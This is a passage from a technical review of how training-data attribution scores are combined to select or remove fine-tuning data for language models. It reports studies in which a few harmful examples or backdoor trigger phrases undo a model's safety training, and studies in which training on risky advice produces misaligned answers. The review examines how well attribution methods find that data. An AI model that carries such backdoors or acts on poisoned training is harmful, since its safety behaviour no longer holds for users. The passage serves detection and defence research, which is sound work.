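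When Humane and colleagues removed half the data using their signed-square formula instead of the cutoffs, their method stayed slightly ahead on GSM8K and AMC23. On GPQA it scored 16.5 percent, against 21.3 percent for random removal. Fine-tuning a Qwen math model on the subsets chosen with Llama also gave no consistent benefit, so an example that hurts one model may not hurt another.

The study doesn't test pruning by average score alone or by average rank alone, so it can't show whether requiring both to agree helps. The sign is also worth checking when reimplementing the method, because the printed formula measures how much an example raises the loss on an answer, while the pruning rules depend on how much it lowers that loss.

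### A negative result for harmful data

Li and colleagues tested whether attribution can find harmful fine-tuning data. They mixed 20 harmful prompts and answers with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on each mixture. Even the most diluted mixture undid the models' safety training. The share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered rose from 0.24 percent to about 90 percent.

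They then scored the training data against each harmful output. The first column for each model shows how often the top-ranked training example was harmful, and the second shows what share of the 20 harmful examples ranked in the top 20. All results are for the mixture with 230 harmless examples.

| Method | Llama 2, top example | Llama 2, top 20 | Mistral, top example | Mistral, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
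| Gradient dot product | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| DataInf | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Representation similarity | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |
| Random order | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

LiSSA is the iterative approximation to influence functions that Koh and Liang used. Representation similarity uses no gradients and compares the model's internal representations of the two texts at their last token. It almost always ranked a harmful example first, but on Mistral it left most of the other harmful examples outside the top 20, which is also a poor result for someone who wants to delete them all.

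The gradient methods had similar trouble with backdoors, in which a trigger phrase in the prompt makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. With one trigger phrase in the training data, these methods ranked an example with the right phrase first in 72 to 82 percent of cases. With five phrases, they did so in 16 to 43 percent, while representation similarity stayed above 95 percent.

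#### What the result says about combining scores

In these detection tests, Li and colleagues evaluate the ranking for each test point separately, without combining them. Finding 13 percent of the training examples responsible, when random selection would find 8 percent, is a weak signal, but it can add up over hundreds of test points if the errors differ from one to the next.

The Llama 2 results suggest that the errors don't differ much between test points. The dot product and LiSSA put a harmful example first far less often than a random ranking would. This would happen if the same few harmless examples had large gradients and topped nearly every column. No way of averaging or ranking across columns would remove such examples, but row normalization might. Gradient cosine would be an easy first test of this.

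Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether training has converged, and a mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behavior. To support the third, they show that harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters about equally far, though only harmful fine-tuning made the model unsafe. This argument is weaker than it looks, because influence functions use the direction of the parameter change as well as its size, and two changes of equal size can have very different effects.

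Vitel and Chhabra reply that these experiments used the default setting, which averages over all the layers. This does limit the negative result, because a few layers with large gradients can determine a score computed from all the layers. The harmful examples might be easier to find from a single layer or from a vote among layers.

The reply doesn't show that they are. Vitel and Chhabra got their gains on mislabeled text classification data, using other versions of the models, and they measured accuracy after deletion. They don't report rerunning the tests for harmful data or backdoors. Their point about the default setting also concerns layers, since the original detection tests had no combined ranking over test points to improve. Rescoring the same mixtures one layer at a time would answer the question, and Li and colleagues have published their code.

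### Looking beyond the average over checkpoints

Attribution methods that track a model through training also combine scores across checkpoints, and averaging them can hide a harmful example too. LESS compares the gradients of a training example and a test point at several checkpoints and takes the mean. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole distribution instead.

At each checkpoint, their method measures how well the test gradient matches the gradients of a random batch that includes the training example, and then of a batch that leaves it out. This gives two groups of numbers. The more easily a threshold can separate the groups, the more influential the example. If a threshold puts a share α of the first group and a share β of the second on the wrong side, the influence is

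$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Error rates of 50 percent give μ = 0, and error rates of 16 percent give μ of about 2. The method tries many thresholds and keeps the μ that is largest in absolute value.

Panda and colleagues tested this on instruction data containing 50 answers slanted against Joe Biden and 50 slanted answers on abortion. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the data and used ten two-choice questions per topic as test points. For Biden, the top 20 percent of their ranking contained more than 60 percent of the slanted examples, compared with 44 percent for LESS, averaged over three training runs. Over the full dataset, the scores also varied 64 percent less between runs, relative to their size.

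LESS and *f-INE* can rank the same example differently, as they did with a short story about Biden's childhood in which only the closing lines are slanted. The two groups of numbers had nearly the same mean, so LESS gave the story a low rank. But the match was unusually strong at a few checkpoints, so *f-INE* ranked it in the top 10 percent. A drawback of using more than the mean is that the largest μ over many thresholds can also reflect chance differences between checkpoints.

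These results don't show which aggregator to use over test points, because the comparison with LESS varies only how the method uses the checkpoints. The published algorithm takes one test point at a time, so anyone reproducing the experiment should check the code to see how it combines the scores for the ten questions into one ranking.

### When removing the examples changes little

Even when a ranking identifies relevant examples, removing them may not change the model's behavior. In the July 2026 post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained version of the open model OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples. They picked seven behaviors that seemed to come from the fine-tuning, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they removed the top-ranked 10 or 25 percent of the examples and retrained.

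For most of the behaviors, though not for refusing harmful requests, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones. It made no clear difference whether the ranking came from influence functions, the model's internal activations or a second language model that read each example. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10 percent didn't make the model say such things less.

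Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of these behaviors earlier and that almost any chat data brings them out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone still produced most of them, though it didn't increase refusals. If they are right, the fine-tuning data contains no specific harmful examples for an aggregator to find.

The same methods did better when the cause was known. Training on risky financial advice makes models misbehave on unrelated questions too. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed the half of the data that each method ranked highest. Misaligned answers fell from 18.7 percent to 12.2 percent with influence functions and to 0 with the language model that read the examples, compared with 13.9 percent with random removal.

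In the same test, another method, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for contrasting good and bad responses, reduced misaligned answers to 2.7 percent. This is consistent with the case for contrast sets, but the classifier also differs from influence functions in many other ways. A method based on how fine-tuning shifts the activations removed 68 percent of the risky examples, slightly fewer than the 71 percent removed using influence functions, yet it reduced misaligned answers to 6.1 percent. The number of risky examples removed is therefore an imperfect guide to the effect of removing them. The experiments compare attribution methods and don't test whether combining the target questions differently would help.

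Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, separate the choice of examples from what people do with them. Their main target is abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They average the log-likelihood per token over 300 suitable responses and use influence functions to rank the fine-tuning data of four models. They then delete the 2.5 percent of examples at each end of the ranking or double their weight, and retrain with the data in the same order.

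Deleting the examples selected by the ranking had weak and inconsistent effects compared with deleting random examples, and some effects went in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses in the selected examples with abstentions increased abstention much more than deletion did, and more than the same edit to random examples. The ranking had therefore identified examples that were useful to edit, even though deleting them had little effect.

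The pattern was similar for refusals of harmful requests. The table shows OLMo2-7B's safety score on one benchmark, WJB-Harmful. Higher scores are safer, and training on the unmodified data gives 0.792.

| Examples chosen | Deleted | Responses rewritten as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest influence on refusing | 0.784 | 0.831 |
| Highest influence on refusing | 0.784 | 0.880 |
| Random | 0.763 | 0.795 |

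Deleting the examples that supposedly weaken refusal gave the same score as deleting those that supposedly strengthen it. The two deletions also tied on HarmBench, another safety benchmark, at 0.825. Rewriting examples worked better but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Luo and colleagues think this is probably because their target set was so broad. Harmless prompts with helpful answers would be a natural contrast set to try. They compare several methods of choosing examples but always average over the target responses, so deletion might still work better with a different aggregator.

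*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports a more encouraging result. In the setting it calls "Homogenous", removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made retrained models safer than removing the 30 that other detection methods chose. The figures are averages over five runs of the finished model, which reduces noise from sampling its answers but not from training. *DATE-LM* used LESS as a fixed method and did not compare aggregators.

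These mixed results suggest checking whether removal can work before comparing rankings. One way is to delete an entire suspected source, such as all the financial advice, and retrain. If the behavior persists, a better ranking of that source won't help. If it disappears, each ranking can be judged by how close it comes to that result while deleting far less data.

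## Selecting training data for one task

To fine-tune a model for one task, people often start with a large pool of candidate training examples, a few test points from the task and a budget of B examples. They want the B examples that will give the lowest loss on new inputs from that task. Nobody can train on every subset, so they score each candidate against each test point and use an aggregator to choose which B to keep.

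The selected set is often tiny compared with the pool. Choosing 500 examples out of 198,000 uses the top 0.25% of the ranking. There are usually few test points too, sometimes fewer than ten.

### Why coverage matters

The main reason to spread the selection over the test points is that similar training examples have diminishing returns. For instance, a model learns less from the hundredth worked example of long division than from the first. If the effects of training examples were additive, sorting by average score would be enough.

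Suppose each candidate helps exactly one of ten test points, and k examples for the same test point lower its loss by √k. Selecting 100 examples for one test point lowers the total loss by 10, while selecting ten for each test point lowers it by about 31.6. Both selections have the same total attribution score, because every candidate scores 1 on the test point it helps and 0 on the others.

Ranking candidates by their maximum score can produce a lopsided selection. Suppose one of ten test points is a common type of question, and 5,000 candidates score above 0.5 on it. The other nine are unusual, and no candidate scores above 0.4 on any of them. With a budget of 1,000, the maximum selects all 1,000 examples for the first test point. The average does the same if each candidate scores about zero on every test point but one. Greedy round-robin selects 100 examples for each test point.

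### How LESS scores a candidate

Most of the evidence on selection rules is based on scores from LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024. LESS resembles TracIn with cosine similarity between gradients, but it accounts for Adam, the optimizer most people use to train language models.

Adam doesn't step along the gradient itself. It keeps a running average of past gradients, m, and a running average of their squares, v, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This shrinks the step for parameters whose gradients are usually large. LESS calculates the step that Adam would take on candidate i at a saved checkpoint:

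$$u_i = \frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i + \epsilon}}, \qquad \hat m_i = \frac{0.9\,m + 0.1\,g_i}{1-0.9^{\,t+1}},$$

where t is the number of steps so far and ε is a small constant. The formula for $\hat v_i$ has the same form, with weights of 0.999 and 0.001. The attribution score compares this step with the test gradient at each checkpoint c:

$$A_{ij} = \sum_c \bar\eta_c\,\cos\!\big(\Pi^\top q_j^{(c)},\; \Pi^\top u_i^{(c)}\big).$$

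Here Π is a random projection, and $\bar\eta_c$ is the average learning rate between the previous checkpoint and this one.

Nayak and colleagues train the model with LoRA on 10,000 random candidates for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each epoch. They project every gradient and every step to 8,192 dimensions and scale the learning rates to sum to 1, so the scores lie between −1 and 1.

The running average m is the same for every candidate, so it tends to raise or lower all the scores in a column together. This has little effect on the ranking for one test point. But the maximum compares raw scores across columns, so it would favor test points whose gradients align with m. Nobody appears to have measured how large this shift is.

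LESS takes a lot of computation because it needs the gradient of every candidate in the pool. A much smaller model can sometimes supply these gradients. When Nayak and colleagues chose data for Llama 2 7B using gradients from two models with 135 million parameters each, the selections matched or beat random ones on all five tasks. Selections made with another small model, Pythia 160M, often did no better than random.

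### Five rules on the same scores

Earlier studies of selection are hard to compare because they differ in several ways. Xia and colleagues used LESS scores to select 13,533 examples from one pool, while Ivison and colleagues used the model's internal representations to select 10,000 examples from a different pool by round-robin. Nayak and colleagues keep the LESS scores fixed and vary only the rule for combining them.

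The paper compares round-robin, the maximum (its "doubly greedy" rule), KNN-Uniform, KNN-KDE and a new rule based on unbalanced optimal transport. The original LESS procedure averages within subtasks before taking the maximum, so a poor result for the maximum rule here may not apply to LESS as published.

Optimal transport is the problem of moving weight from one set of points to another at the lowest total cost. Each of the m test points starts with a weight of 1/m, which the method divides among the candidates. The cost of moving weight to a candidate, $C_{ij} = (1-A_{ij})/2$, is higher when its score is lower. An extra term spreads the weight over several candidates instead of giving it all to the best match. The method then selects the B candidates that receive the most total weight.

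"Unbalanced" means that the candidates don't each have to receive a fixed share. Under the settings in this study, the penalty for uneven shares is so small that the weight going from test point j to candidate i is close to

$$P_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{e^{50A_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{50A_{kj}}}.$$

A candidate that scores 0.1 higher than another gets about 150 times the weight, so only close matches have much influence. As in KNN-Uniform, the weights in each column add up to 1/m, so a test point can't dominate just because all its scores are high. Of the five rules, only the maximum compares raw scores from different columns without such a limit.

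The main experiment fine-tunes Llama 2 7B on selections from Tulu V2, a general collection of instructions and responses, at budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples. The pool has about 198,000 examples. Each result is an average over three training seeds, and the random baseline uses three separate draws. The last two columns below show how many examples round-robin takes for each test point.

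| Task | Content | Test points | Per test point, B = 500 | Per test point, B = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | hard reasoning problems | 81 | 6 | 123 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic and professional questions | 70 | 7 | 143 |
| Codex | programming | 16 | 31 | 625 |
| TyDiQA | questions in nine languages | 9 | 56 | 1,111 |
| GSM8K | grade-school math | 8 | 62 | 1,250 |

Round-robin tended to give the highest accuracy at small budgets, while optimal transport and KNN-KDE did better at large ones. The maximum did worse than the other rules on three of the five tasks. Nayak and colleagues suspect that it selects examples close to only some of the test points, as in the example with one common question.

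Optimal transport also gave the lowest loss on three tasks, and the maximum often gave the highest loss at large budgets. These losses were measured on the same test points that guided the selection, so the accuracy figures, which come from separate test sets, are better evidence.

The study gives good reason to avoid ranking by the maximum of raw scores. But it doesn't test the plain average, which most people would otherwise use, so it can't show whether round-robin is better than that.

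### Why the best rule may depend on the budget

Round-robin selects the same number of examples for every test point, regardless of how many good matches each one has. Suppose a GSM8K test point has only 200 good matches. A total budget of 500 examples causes no problem, but with a budget of 10,000, round-robin must select about a thousand poor matches for that test point. Optimal transport gives the 200 good matches a lot of weight for that test point and the other candidates almost none. After selecting the 200, it fills the rest of the budget with candidates that match other test points.

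The settings of the nearest-neighbor rules also favor large budgets. Nayak and colleagues made the neighborhoods large enough for at least 10,000 candidates to receive some weight. With eight test points, that means an average of at least 1,250 neighbors each. KNN-Uniform gives every neighbor the same weight, so at a budget of 500 it selects candidates by how many of the eight neighborhoods they fall in. Many candidates tie, and an excellent match for one test point can rank below a mediocre match for two. Smaller neighborhoods might have done better at small budgets.

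The budget also changes the length of training. With two passes over the data and 128 examples per update, the model gets 8 updates at a budget of 500 and nearly 160 at a budget of 10,000. Round-robin's advantage at small budgets therefore comes from very short training runs, and it might not hold when the model trains on a small dataset for many passes.

### Where the pattern breaks down

Tests on four newer models gave broadly similar results when the pool stayed the same. For example, round-robin did best on BBH with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, and optimal transport was often best with Olmo 3 7B on MMLU-Pro at larger budgets.

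Changing the pool had a larger effect. Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more math, code and safety data. No rule consistently beat the others across tasks, budgets and models. The gradient scores also lost much of their advantage, with simpler similarity measures often matching or beating LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K. A result from one pool is therefore weak evidence about which rule to use on another.

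Random selections often performed as well as the chosen ones, especially at larger budgets. Both pools were carefully curated, so even a random sample contains mostly useful examples. Qwen3 4B did better on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning. A comparison of aggregators therefore needs two baselines, a random selection of the same size and the original model, because even the best aggregator could make the model worse.

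Another experiment suggests that the choice of aggregator can improve results only to a limited extent. Nayak and colleagues ranked the whole Tulu V2 pool in round-robin order, divided it into ten groups, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. With LESS scores, loss on the test points rose steadily from the first group to the last, and accuracy fell on four of the five tasks. They then divided the first group, about 20,000 examples, into ten smaller ones. Loss still rose further down the ranking, but accuracy differed little. Many different selections from the top tenth of the pool may therefore work about equally well.

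Lower loss on the test points doesn't guarantee higher accuracy either. In the first of these experiments, training on the nearest examples according to an ordinary text-similarity model gave higher accuracy on four tasks than training on the nearest examples according to LESS, even though the loss was much higher. A better way of combining scores won't correct for scores that estimate the wrong quantity.

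### What the distance bound shows

Nayak and colleagues argue that all these rules are attempts to select examples that resemble the test points as a group. They measure resemblance with the 1-Wasserstein distance, $W_1$. If each set has a total weight of 1, split equally among its points, $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the weight must move to turn one set into the other.

Suppose the test points lie at 0 and 1 on a line. Four selected examples at 0.1 are close to the first test point, but half of their weight has to move to the second, so $W_1$ is 0.5. Two examples at 0.2 and two at 0.8 give a $W_1$ of only 0.2. The maximum would rank the first selection higher because each of its examples is closer to its nearest test point.

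When B is a multiple of the number of test points, round-robin selects the same number of examples for each test point. The average distance between each selected example and the test point it was selected for is then an upper bound on $W_1$, so choosing close matches on every turn keeps $W_1$ low.

Write S for the selected examples, Q for the test points that guided the selection and T for the final test set. The bound on the model's loss on T is

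$$L_T \le W_1(S,Q) + W_1(Q,T) + L_S + \text{sampling error} + \tilde\lambda ,$$

where $L_S$ is the training loss. The last term, $\tilde\lambda$, is large when the pool has no subset of size B that would train a model to do well on all three sets. Lowering the first term lowers the limit on the final loss if the other terms stay the same. They may not. A selection can be close to the test points but full of contradictory answers, which raises the training loss. The second term also can't improve however good the aggregator is, because it measures how well the test points represent the task.

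The assumptions rule out the experiments that the bound is supposed to explain:

- The loss must have the form |y − f(x)|^q, be convex and satisfy the triangle inequality. Convexity requires q to be at least 1 and the triangle inequality requires it to be at most 1, which leaves only absolute error. Language models train on cross-entropy.
- The number of test points must exceed a constant times $\delta^{-(d+2)}$, where d is the number of features and the bound holds with probability 1 − 2δ. With 8,192 features and δ = 0.05, that factor has more than 10,000 digits. The experiments use between 8 and 81 test points.
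- The underlying theorem is about random samples. A set of examples that someone selected for their closeness to the test points isn't one.

A second theorem limits how much the closest possible selection can gain over a random one. Part of this limit shrinks in proportion to $B^{-1/d}$ as the budget grows. Nayak and colleagues connect this with the narrowing gap they observed on MMLU-Pro. But with 8,192 features, increasing the budget from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces that part by only 0.04 percent. They note that the data may vary in far fewer directions than the number of features suggests. With ten effective dimensions, the reduction would be 26 percent. The theorem also requires a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't have.

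The distance gives an intuitive reason to value coverage, but the case for round-robin or optimal transport rests on the experiments.

### Best rank in STRIDE

*STRIDE* uses best rank to select data for each task in FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions. Its budget covers every test point, but only about the top dozen candidates for each, or more if the same candidates rank highly for several test points.

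A comparison of attribution methods under this rule measures how well each method chooses examples for those few places. It doesn't test whether scores are comparable in size across test points, whether the ranking below those places is right, or whether the method can identify an example that hurts performance on other test points.

This matters for *STRIDE* because of how it produces its scores. For each of K overlapping random subsets of the training data, it learns a small adjustment to a frozen model that imitates the effect of training on that subset. It then applies the adjustments at one test point and records the K resulting drops in loss in a vector y. If M is a table of zeros and ones that records which examples belong to which subset, the scores for that test point are the w that minimizes

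$$\tfrac12\lVert y - Mw\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The second term sets weak scores to zero, on the assumption that only a few training examples have much effect on any one prediction. An example that helps every test point slightly could therefore score zero on all of them, even if its total effect is large. Best rank would pass over such an example anyway, but the average depends on these small scores. A method designed to find a few strong influences could therefore do well under best rank but less well under the average.

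### Matching pretraining documents to benchmarks

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found the maximum clearly better than the average for selecting pretraining data, which at first seems to contradict the fine-tuning results. The paper introduces BETR, a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. BETR measures this similarity by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a text model produces to represent meaning. The scores don't estimate the effect of training on a document, but they form the same kind of matrix as attribution scores.

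BETR first embeds a sample of 10 million documents and more than 14,000 examples from the training sets of ten benchmarks. Each benchmark example ranks all the documents by similarity. If $R_{ij}$ is the rank of document i for benchmark example j, the two main ways to combine the ranks are

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \log_2\frac{1}{R_{ij}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_j\, \log_2\frac{1}{R_{ij}} .$$

The second formula is best rank. The first is similar to the rank sum, but its logarithm gives more weight to the top ranks. With two benchmark examples, a document that ranks 1st for one and 1,000,000th for the other gets the same average under the first formula as a document that ranks 1,000th for both. The first document does much better than the second under best rank, but much worse under the rank sum.

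BETR then trains a simple classifier to recognize the top 10 percent of the sampled documents, applies it to the whole pool and keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the text. The table shows average accuracy on the ten benchmarks for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens.

| How BETR combines the benchmark examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best rank over individual examples | 62.2 |
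| Clusters of similar examples | 60.3 to 60.6 |
| One average embedding per benchmark | 59.5 |
| One average embedding for all benchmarks | 58.3 |
| Average of log ranks | 58.2 |

Accuracy was 56.0 without filtering. Averaging the embeddings before scoring and averaging the log ranks afterwards gave nearly the same result, and both lost about two thirds of the gain from filtering. The method did worse the more it averaged the benchmark examples together before scoring.

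#### Why one maximum works and the other doesn't

Best rank and the maximum of raw scores treat a test point with high scores very differently. In the earlier example with ten test points, the maximum of raw scores gave all 1,000 places to the one common question. Best rank would select about the top 100 candidates for each test point, much as round-robin does. The good results for best rank in BETR are therefore consistent with the poor results for the maximum of raw scores in fine-tuning.

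The average of log ranks also puts the test points on a common scale, but it still fails. No web page is close to thousands of unrelated questions about science, trivia and grammar, so the average favors pages that are moderately similar to many questions over pages that are very useful for a few. A good rule for this kind of selection has to make the test points comparable and also reward a strong match with just one of them. Best rank and round-robin do both, and optimal transport does too because its weights rise steeply with the score.

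This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tests it directly. The most useful experiment would compare the average, the maximum, best rank and round-robin on the same matrix of LESS scores at several budgets. If the explanation is right, best rank should perform close to round-robin and much better than the maximum.

Three other differences could keep the four-point gap in BETR from reappearing in fine-tuning for one task. BETR's benchmark examples came from ten benchmarks. Test points from a single task are more alike, so averaging them should lose less. BETR also uses its ranks only to train a classifier, and some of the gap may come from how easily the classifier learns each ranking. Finally, attribution scores, unlike similarity scores, can show that an example helps one test point while hurting others. Best rank ignores that information, so it loses more with attribution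 scores than with similarity scores.

Each rule in the BETR comparison kept 10 percent of the text, but the best share depends on the size of the training run. In a separate experiment, it rose from the top 3 percent for runs of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to the top 30 percent for runs of 10²³. A larger selection can include broadly useful documents as well as close matches, so the gap between the rules could narrow.

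Selecting for one task can also greatly lower scores on others. When BETR selected training data using only examples from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the model scored 61.5 percent on that benchmark but only 28.7 percent on MMLU, a four-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing gives 25 percent. Selecting for MMLU instead raised the MMLU score to 53.0 percent and lowered the HellaSwag score to 50.8 percent.

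## Selecting training data for several tasks at once

Data chosen for one task can make a model much worse at others, so a model meant for several tasks needs training data chosen for all of them together. Each task has its own test points, so combining the scores takes two steps, first within each task and then across tasks.

The rule for combining scores within a task can differ from the rule for combining them across tasks. Averaging within a task makes sense when its test points are similar questions, because the average is less noisy than any single score. Averaging across tasks involves a judgment about priorities, since it lets a gain in programming make up for a loss in translation.

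Nayak and colleagues skip the first level by putting the matrices for all their tasks side by side and treating the result as one large task. On Llama 3.2 3B, the results closely followed the single-task ones. But pooling gives more weight to tasks with more test points. With the test sets from the single-task experiments, round-robin would give BBH (81 test points) 44 percent of the turns and GSM8K (8 test points) 4 percent. Using the same number of test points for every task avoids this, as does rotating through tasks instead of test points.

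### The maximum over tasks

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, average within tasks and take the maximum across them. At each checkpoint c, they average the test gradients of subtask k to get $\bar q_k^{(c)}$ and compare that average with $u_i^{(c)}$, the step Adam would take on candidate i:

$$s_i = \max_k \sum_c \bar\eta_c \cos\!\big(\bar q_k^{(c)},\, u_i^{(c)}\big).$$

A candidate therefore ranks high if it helps any one of the subtasks.

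They designed this rule for the parts of a single benchmark, such as the 57 subjects in MMLU or the nine languages in TyDiQA. (TyDiQA has one test point per language, so averaging has no effect there.) From a pool of about 270,000 examples, they selected a separate 5 percent for each of three benchmarks. Llama 2 7B scored 2.6 to 3.7 points higher when trained on these selections than on random ones. This supports using the rule for related subtasks that share a format, but doesn't show that it works across unrelated tasks.

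Like any maximum of raw scores, this rule lets a task with generally larger scores fill the selection.

Later studies apply the rule to whole benchmarks, but they average the cosines instead of the gradients. Suppose a task has two test gradients of equal length at right angles, and a training example's step points halfway between them. Its cosine with each test gradient is 0.71, so the average is also 0.71, but its cosine with the averaged gradient is 1. Averaging cosines lowers the scores of tasks with varied test points, so taking the maximum across tasks selects fewer examples for them. The original formula avoids this, so poor results for the "task maximum" in these studies may understate how well LESS works as published.

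### How much the scales differ

*ICONS* measures the scale of task-level scores for ten vision-language benchmarks. The standard deviation is 0.00815 for MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, and 0.00126 for VQAv2, which asks open questions about photos. The averages differ too, from 0.00168 for MME to −0.00028 for POPE, a test of whether models describe objects that aren't there.

These differences are large enough to determine which examples are selected. If VQAv2's scores are roughly normal with a mean near zero, an example in the top 0.1 percent for VQAv2 scores about 0.0039. About 39 percent of examples score higher than that on MME. Selecting 20 percent of the data by each example's maximum score across tasks could therefore fill every place with examples that score high on MME before reaching the best examples for VQAv2.

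Dai and colleagues found similar differences for language models. They scored UltraInteract, a set of about 288,000 math, code and logic examples, against seven benchmarks. MMLU had much higher average scores than BBH, although the training data is closer to BBH's logic problems. Average scores also varied between test points in the same task. For IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, they spanned more than 0.0025, while the highest for any test point in the study was only 0.001. These averages include any shift that Adam's running average of past gradients adds to a whole column, and this shift can't be distinguished from a real benefit using the averages alone.

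*ATHENA* (2026) has the same problem with robot demonstrations. It separately sums each demonstration's influence on its own task and its influence on all the other tasks. The two sums have different scales, so it converts each into a normalized, sorted score before combining them.

#### Does answer length explain it?

LESS uses cosine similarity to offset the larger gradients of short texts. With plain dot products, Xia and colleagues got markedly worse models.

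Cosine similarity ignores the gradient's magnitude, but answer length may also affect its direction. Dai and colleagues found that benchmarks with shorter answers tended to have higher average scores, with MMLU the most extreme case. The correlation was −0.77 across six of the seven benchmarks. They left out IFEval, which didn't fit the pattern. With six points, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

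The pattern nearly disappears across individual test points, where the correlation is −0.08, and there is no clear negative relationship within any task. Length may explain part of the difference between tasks, but correcting for length alone wouldn't make the scores comparable. Dividing each column by its spread doesn't require knowing why the tasks differ.

### BIDS: helping the tasks that have least

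Dai and colleagues first tested the task maximum with 50 test points for each benchmark. At a 10 percent budget, more of the selected examples had their highest average attribution score on MMLU than on any other task. Yet Llama-3-8B scored 64.7 percent on MMLU after training on the selection, compared with 64.9 percent after training on random data.

MMLU accuracy barely changed with the choice of data. Every selection in the main Llama experiments scored between 64.5 and 65.2 percent, and one pass over the full dataset scored 64.1. High attribution scores predict a lower loss, but a lower loss does not always mean higher accuracy. Examples selected for MMLU left less room for examples that could help tasks that could still improve.

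BIDS, their alternative, converts the columns to z-scores and repeatedly adds the example that most exceeds the selection's average at any one test point. Once the selection T contains an example, the mean that z-scoring subtracts cancels out of this comparison, which leaves

$$\Delta_i = \max_j \frac{A_{ij}-\bar A_{Tj}}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\bar A_{Tj}$ is the average raw score of the selected examples at test point j.

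BIDS aims to balance tasks, but it never averages scores within a task. It compares 350 individual test points, and the tasks have equal weight only in that each contributes 50 test points. The full matrix takes up about 800 MB, and selection takes under a minute on one H100 GPU.

The table shows results for a 10 percent budget. Each figure is the plain average of the seven benchmark scores.

| Selection rule | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
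|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Task maximum | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| Maximum over individual test points | 45.0 | 41.1 |
| Sum over all test points | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Maximum of z-scores, without iteration | 45.6 | 41.6 |
| BIDS | 46.0 | 42.5 |

#### How far to trust the gains

These gaps are small, and there are no confidence intervals. The random result averages two draws of data. For IFEval, Dai and colleagues take the median of three runs because the scores vary a lot, but this median doesn't capture variation from training.

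Scores on the coding benchmark HumanEval are consistent with a test of 114 problems, so solving one more problem raises the average over the seven benchmarks by 0.13 points. Solving three or four more would be enough to produce the 0.4-point gain from iteration on Llama. Most of that gain actually came from MBPP, another coding benchmark, while scores on three of the seven fell slightly.

The consistency of the results is better evidence for BIDS than any single difference in score. Across two models and budgets of 5, 10 and 15 percent, BIDS scored at least as high as every other rule based on the same scores. Removing iteration never raised the average, and removing normalization as well lowered it in all six cases. The six cases aren't independent, though, because the three selections for each model come from the same matrix.

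Much of BIDS's advantage over random data comes from IFEval, where it gained 3.3 to 5.6 points in all six cases, which is probably a real effect. On the other six benchmarks, BIDS leads random selection on Llama by 0.8 points at the 5 percent budget and 0.4 at 10 percent, but trails it by 0.2 at 15 percent. On Mistral, it leads by 0.3 to 0.8 points. BIDS therefore seems to find examples that teach instruction following with little loss in other skills, but the evidence for broader improvement is weaker.

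The same caution applies to the claim that training on 15 percent of the data can beat training on all of it. Llama averaged 47.1 after four passes over a BIDS selection, compared with 46.9 after one pass over the full dataset. Without IFEval, the full dataset's average is 0.8 points higher.

Dai and colleagues found larger differences when they selected 10 percent of a different pool, the data that LESS originally used, and tested five benchmarks. BIDS averaged 44.4, random selection 38.4 and the task maximum 37.8. Most of the gap between BIDS and the task maximum came from BBH, where BIDS scored 53.5 percent and the task maximum 24.3 percent. Models trained on the task maximum's selection tended to stop after writing "Let's think step by step". Over the other four benchmarks, BIDS led by only about one point. An unbalanced selection can evidently cause a serious failure of this kind, but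 the size of this gap is weak evidence of how much better BIDS would usually be.

#### What normalization and iteration change

Compared with taking the maximum over individual test points, normalization gave more places in the selection to MMLU, the two math benchmarks and IFEval, and fewer to BBH and coding, so it didn't work by reducing MMLU's share. MMLU dominated when the rule averaged scores within each task first, but not when it compared individual test points.

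A likely reason is that averaging 50 columns removes much of the variation within a task and leaves the differences between task means, of which MMLU's is the highest. The maximum over individual columns depends more on the spread of each column's scores. Whether a rule takes the maximum over task averages or over individual columns can therefore change which tasks need correcting.

Iteration probably adds less than normalization because the selection's average soon becomes stable. At a 10 percent budget, BIDS selects about 28,800 examples. Once it has selected 10,000, adding another moves the average by about a ten-thousandth of the difference between that example's scores and the average. BIDS then behaves much like ranking examples by their maximum z-score, except that it penalizes scores for test points where the selection's average is already high.

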